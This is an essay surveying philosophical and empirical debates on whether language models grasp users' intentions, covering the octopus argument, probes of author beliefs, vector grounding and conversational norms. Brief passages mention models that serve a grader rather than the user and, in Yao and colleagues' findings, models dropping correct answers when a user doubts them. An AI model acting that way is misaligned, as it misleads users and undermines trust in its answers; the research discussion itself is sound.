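The most direct test of whether a model relies on surface cues uses pairs of requests. Some pairs keep the same words but change the user's aim, and others express the same aim in unfamiliar words. Researchers should leave whole types of clue out of training, not just individual sentences. For example, they could take a model trained to clarify image requests and test it on travel requests, including some that need no clarification. If it had learned only which details people usually want in a picture, it would ask too many questions or the wrong ones.

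Such pairs can't identify a model that serves users only because its grader rewards this, because that model also has to infer the user's aim to predict its score. To find it, researchers have to use cases where the supposed grader's preferences conflict with the user's aim, as Højmark and colleagues did. The reply should still follow the user's aim.

Looking inside the model can add evidence that replies alone don't. If a representation of the user's aim drives the reply, changing that representation should change the reply in the matching direction, including in situations that weren't used to find it. The test needs to include users with opposite aims, because Kwon's steering also suppressed feedback for people who had asked for criticism. Running the test before and after a repair would show whether training strengthened the link between the aim and the reply or only made certain phrases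 more common.

A small artificial world makes it easier to study whether reinforcement learning builds a new procedure or strengthens an old one. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model on short chains of rules for rewriting symbols and then rewarded it only for correct final answers. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems it had not trained on. Because the researchers know exactly what the pretraining data contained and can check every step the model writes, they can see how it solved them.

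A similar experiment on communication could use invented speakers with known aims and knowledge. Researchers would teach the model the basic conventions in pretraining and reward only successful replies. They would then test it on speakers who use a familiar phrase for a new purpose, and on graders who reward the wrong interpretation. Because they would know the speaker's aim and all the training data, they could rule out many shortcuts that remain possible in tests on ordinary chat models.

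## Whether inferring an intention counts as grasping it

Even if a model in such an experiment reliably inferred what the invented speakers wanted, including when they used familiar phrases for new purposes, some linguists and philosophers would still deny that it understood anyone. Debates about this often conflate whether a model can recognise what a user is trying to get across with whether it has intentions of its own.

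To understand a user, an assistant only has to recognise what the user intends. With "Have you seen my phone?", it has to recognise that the user wants to find the phone, but it doesn't have to want anything itself. Whether it means anything by replying "It's in your bag" is a separate question about the assistant as a speaker. That question matters, for example, when deciding whether an assistant can make a promise or tell a lie.

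The word "intention" adds to the confusion because it has several uses, which Leighton separates in *Do LLMs Speak?*. A speaker with a communicative intention in Grice's sense wants the hearer to respond in some way, wants the hearer to recognise this, and wants that recognition to be part of the reason for the response. An ordinary intention, such as planning to finish a paper tonight, need not involve a hearer at all. Philosophers also use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, which even a map has. So a model could lack Gricean intentions and still write sentences that are about Paris. A model's text can also express someone else's intention. If a user asks a model to draft an apology to a colleague, the apology conveys what the user wants to convey, whatever is going on inside the model.

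### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the best-known argument that language models can't understand what people mean. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They distinguish meaning from form, which is the marks, bytes or sounds that make up a message. Meaning, for them, is a set of pairs

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents that people can use them to evoke. Understanding is working out the intent i from the expression e. The hearer starts with what the words conventionally mean, then adds knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. By this definition, understanding requires recognising an intention, not having one.

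The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To understand an expression is to work out the communicative intent behind it.
2. Communicative intents are about something outside language, such as a window that someone wants open.
3. A language model learns only from form.
4. Form alone does not contain enough information to learn how expressions relate to intents.
5. Therefore a language model cannot learn to understand.

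The octopus illustrates the fourth premise. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

While A chats about her day, the octopus may pass as B, because small talk only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B did after similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, but the octopus has no useful answer.

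Bender and Koller also give a plainer example, in which a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any information about what the programs do, and is then asked to run one. The test is unfair because the training data leave out the connection between code and what it does, and they say this is the point.

The weakest part of the argument is the prediction that the octopus would eventually be found out. When Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2 in 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Models soon improved, and Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) pointed out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that they often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Bender and Koller did not expect more text to help, because people constantly form new intentions and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a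 learner that generalises doesn't need to memorise every reply.

One could keep the conclusion by treating good replies as mimicry. Bender and Koller allow for a similar response about translation. They write that if models trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as models trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their argument, or it might show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. But if someone reclassifies every success this way, no reply could count against their argument, which then rests on a definition rather than on evidence.

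The third premise limits the argument to base models. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from data that go beyond form, such as pairs of sentences that people have labelled for whether one follows from the other. Chat models get this kind of information when people compare their replies or a program checks whether their code runs. In a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that models have become more multimodal and more often work inside systems with tools. The octopus is therefore a poor analogy for today's assistants, even if the argument is right about base models.

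### Traces of the author in the text

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives a reason to doubt the fourth premise. People write because they believe and want things, so their texts carry traces of those beliefs and desires. He describes the process in three steps:

(B, D) ~ p(B, D)
I ~ p(I | B, D)
U ~ p(U | I)

An author's beliefs and desires lead to a communicative intention, which leads to an utterance. The model receives only the utterance, but it will predict the rest of a document better if it infers what kind of author wrote the beginning.

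Andreas tested this on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and a third believe both, even where the two sets contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements by one author. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote them. A linear probe could identify the type of author from the network's activity at the fifth token 98% of the time.

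This is about as good as possible. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, and authors choose statements at random, then after n statements that all come from A, Bayes' rule gives

P(author believes only A) = 1 / (1 + 2⁻ⁿ)

For five statements, this probability is 97%. Articles that mix the two sets reveal their author's type for certain, so an ideal reader of five statements would be right about 98% of the time overall. The network also used the information about author type. When Andreas set its starting state to the average for A-type articles, it wrote as an A-type author 89% of the time.

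A defender of the octopus argument could answer that "A-type author" is just a name for a pattern in the text, so finding it connects the network to nothing outside language. A 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, which Andreas also describes, is harder to dismiss this way. They trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units indicated with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer's rating was high or low, although the network had never seen a rating. Fixing the unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write positive or negative reviews. A rating is evidence, separate from the text, of what the reviewer wanted to convey. Kwon's probes, which detected in base models what a sender wanted, are also evidence against the objection.

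The fourth premise therefore looks false for at least some intentions. It may still hold for others, since the evidence covers only what Andreas calls narrow slices of belief, desire and intention. His view would lose support if models turned out to hold information about these states that did not affect what they write.

He is just as clear that recognising intentions doesn't give a model intentions of its own. The encyclopedia network can write as an A-type author, but it contradicts itself from one article to the next, so he denies that the network as a whole is an agent with communicative intent.

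### Role and causal history

Even if a model has a state that distinguishes people looking for a phone from people showing one off, philosophers can ask what makes that state about phones rather than about the word "phone". Coelho Mollo and Millière call this question the vector grounding problem, because language models work with vectors, which are lists of numbers.

On a functionalist view, a state gets its meaning from what causes it, what follows from it and what it leads the system to do. A state would represent the user's wish to find a phone if it arose from the right messages, combined sensibly with other information and led to helpful replies. Researchers can test all of this, partly by changing the state and seeing what else changes. If those changes made no sense as changes in what the model took the user to want, that would be evidence against the state representing the wish.

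Coelho Mollo and Millière object that relations between states are not enough. Many different networks of relations are internally consistent, and something has to determine which of them is about our world. They accept that text preserves some of the world's structure. In one study they cite, researchers gave GPT-3 a few colour words paired with the numerical codes screens use for them, and it produced good codes for other colour words. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-3's training text may well have included lists of such codes.

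Their own answer adds causal history. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but it can't be wrong about fire. On this view, a representation can be wrong because it has a function. Evolution selected certain brain cells for detecting edges, so it is an error when one fires and there is no edge. A state in a model would be about phones if it carried information about phones, the model used that information, and learning had given the state the function of carrying it.

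Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some text-only models can meet these conditions, especially after human feedback training, and that access to images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting them. The causal chain connects a model to the world through the people who wrote its training text. Feedback can supply the required history if raters reward replies for being right about the world.

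It is uncertain whether raters reward true answers. If they reward confident answers that they can't check, training could give a model's state the function of tracking what raters will accept instead of where phones are. On a causal-history account, what the model's states mean would therefore depend partly on how carefully people graded its answers. Evidence that rewards depended on truth would support the view that these states are grounded in the world, while evidence that rewards depended only on raters' approval would weaken it.

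Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that such a model's states can refer to things, not that the model understands anything. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters here but argues that they haven't solved the problem.

### Do models know how minds cause behaviour?

The philosopher Justin Tiehen objects on different grounds. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing something and making it happen. In church records from Murcia in Spain, the probability of rain was 71% higher on days when the local church had prayed for it in the previous month. The likely reason is that droughts made people pray and also tended to end in rain. So

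P(rain | prayer) > P(rain)

does not imply

P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain)

where do(prayer) means that someone brings the praying about. Pearl holds that no system can learn what causes what from correlations alone, unless it starts with some causal assumptions.

Tiehen reasons that language models learn only correlations and therefore don't understand causes. On the account he adopts, theory of mind is a causal theory in which beliefs and desires combine to produce actions, so he concludes that models lack it. He also concludes that models can't make assertions, because a speaker who asserts something must intend to change what a hearer believes.

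He claims that models can't have intentions about anybody's mental states, but takes no stand on whether they have intentions at all. The conclusion about assertion concerns the model as a speaker, but the claim that models lack theory of mind also gives a reason to doubt that they can recognise a user's intentions, because a model with no concept of wanting could not recognise that a user wants a phone.

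Tiehen explains language models' good scores on false-belief tests by pointing out that although mental states are hidden, the words for them appear in the text. In "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as easy to see as "crying", so a model can learn how such words go together without inferring a hidden cause.

He also says he would change his mind if models constantly lied, pleaded, threatened or bargained to get what they want, as he thinks a model with theory of mind would, but he finds little evidence of this. That test again mixes recognising intentions with having them, because an assistant could understand people very well and have no goals that call for manipulating them.

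The persuasion test by Slater and colleagues, in which GPT-5 did well, is more relevant because it requires choosing actions for their effect on someone's beliefs. Tiehen says models lack this kind of causal reasoning. He could reply that GPT-5 was trained on many stories about deception. A stronger test would use invented creatures whose beliefs arise in unfamiliar ways, so that a model relying on word statistics from human stories would go wrong.

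The premise about correlations is also doubtful for chat models. Text contains reports of experiments and statements about causes. In reinforcement learning, a model's own replies affect the reward it receives, so it learns from the results of its actions. Researchers still disagree about whether this supplies what Pearl says is necessary, and Tiehen acknowledges that some are more optimistic than he is.

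### Fluency and social reasoning

Tiehen thinks a model can use words for mental states well without reasoning about minds. Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between formal and functional competence allows for the same possibility. Formal competence includes knowing that "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" needs "are", even though "bedroom" is closer to the verb, and that "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine although "a days" isn't. Functional competence draws on abilities not specific to language, including social reasoning, knowledge of the world and keeping track of a situation.

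"Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models" warns against assuming that anything good at language must be good at thinking, or that anything bad at thinking must be bad at language. A graceful reply to a grieving user doesn't show that the model worked out what the user needed, nor does a reply that misses the point show that the model's English is poor.

Unlike Bender and Koller, they don't conclude that text can teach only form. People put so much of what they know into words that a model can pick up some abilities that aren't specific to language. They leave open how much a model can learn this way.

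The main evidence that the two kinds of competence are distinct in models is that they developed at different rates. Models of about GPT-2's size already had strong formal skills, which then seemed to level off at a high level. If disabling the units a model needs for social reasoning always damaged its grammar just as much, that would be evidence that models don't separate the two the way human brains do. The ablation results so far are too uncertain to settle this. Even if the two abilities shared a mechanism, they would still be distinct, because a model could perform well on one and badly on the other.

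### Communication with less mind-reading

The dispute over models' intentions matters less if ordinary communication doesn't always need the intentions Grice described. Leighton gives several examples. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" communicates perfectly well, probably without intending anyone to recognise an intention. An official who says "I now pronounce you…" relies on an institution. A passer-by can learn about the weather from a note saying "It's raining", even if its writer was only doodling.

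Theories of language explain such cases differently. According to expressionist views, which Tiehen mentions as a way out of his own argument, an assertion expresses the speaker's belief, and the speaker may not need a concept of belief to make one. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) describes Reto Gubelmann's view that meaning rests on a community's norms for using words. Those norms leave traces in training data, where a model can learn them.

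Other accounts, in the tradition of the philosopher Robert Brandom, treat saying something as taking on a commitment. Someone who says the phone is in the bag should be ready to give a reason, and can't then say it is on the table. Understanding a speaker then largely means keeping track of their commitments and what follows from them.

Leighton argues that models already take part in this practice, since their replies support inferences and they adjust those replies when someone corrects a mistake. He calls this responding to norms. In his view models do not own the norms, which would mean treating a claim as a commitment for which others can hold the speaker accountable.

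If he is right, a model can understand "Could you close the door?" without representing anyone's mind. But shared commitments don't make theory of mind unnecessary, because what "Some of the tests pass" conveys still depends on which results the user has seen.

This account also makes the testable prediction that a competent participant gives up a claim when there is good reason to and otherwise stands by it. Yao and colleagues found that some models gave up even their firmest correct answers when a user expressed doubt, so by that standard those models were not reliable participants.

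### What it takes to follow conversational norms

In *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, Sterken and Kirkpatrick ask what an assistant must do to be a good partner in conversation. They call this conversational alignment and distinguish it from alignment with ethical values, since a model can be honest and harmless but still bad at conversation.

The idea of a conversational scoreboard comes from the philosopher David Lewis. A conversation has a running record, similar to the score and the count of strikes and outs that determine what can happen next in baseball. Suppose Alice says that she saw John at the library. Bob replies that studying won't help John with tomorrow's exam, which adds to the record the assumption that John was studying. Alice removes it by saying that he was reading a novel. The record also includes the question under discussion. If two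 people are deciding where to eat, "My knee is hurting" is a request for somewhere close.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick derive eleven criteria, called CONTEXT-ALIGN, from such theories. Under these criteria, an assistant should, among other things, keep track of shared assumptions, infer implied meanings, notice misunderstandings and help repair them, remember relevant things from earlier conversations, and let users ask what it takes the context to be. The criteria also include that ethical rules should not do disproportionate damage to communication.

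They suspect that current designs can't fully meet these criteria. An assistant that remembers too little loses track of the conversation, while one that remembers too much may answer a question about a bill with advice about an earlier software problem. They also think that training gives a model one fixed manner for all occasions. A professor may joke with colleagues at dinner and speak formally in a lecture the next day, but a model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless applies the same general norms in both settings.

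Sterken and Kirkpatrick support these claims mostly with invented examples, and some of the claims are overstated. They write, for instance, that a user can't persuade a model to be sarcastic without bypassing its safeguards. But Murthy and colleagues found that a short instruction can easily change a model's manner.

Their point about prompts is stronger. A prompt has to make a request and also describe the context, which people talking to each other would mostly share already or work out together. This fits with how rarely models ask clarifying questions, since the user then has to supply whatever is missing. If an assistant kept its assumptions up to date through a long conversation, and changed its manner when a user only hinted, that would be good evidence against a fundamental limit, even without first deciding whether the assistant grasped anything.

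### Where behaviour can't decide

Some of these positions allow two systems to behave identically while only one understands, or means, anything. If developers trained a model in the usual way, and a random number generator happened to produce another with exactly the same weights, the two would give the same reply to every message, and a probe would find the same information in both. On a causal-history account, only the trained model has states that are about phones, while on a purely functional account, either both do or neither does. No test of the two models could show which account is right, so philosophers have to choose by asking which better explains meaning in general.

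The same is true of the claim that a speaker must have Gricean intentions. Tiehen imagines a church whose chatbot answers prayer requests on social media with "Please God, make it rain", exactly when a human employee would. He denies that the chatbot is praying, because it has no idea that anyone might hear and respond. Researchers could look inside the chatbot for a representation of a listener, but the result would not settle whether prayer requires one.
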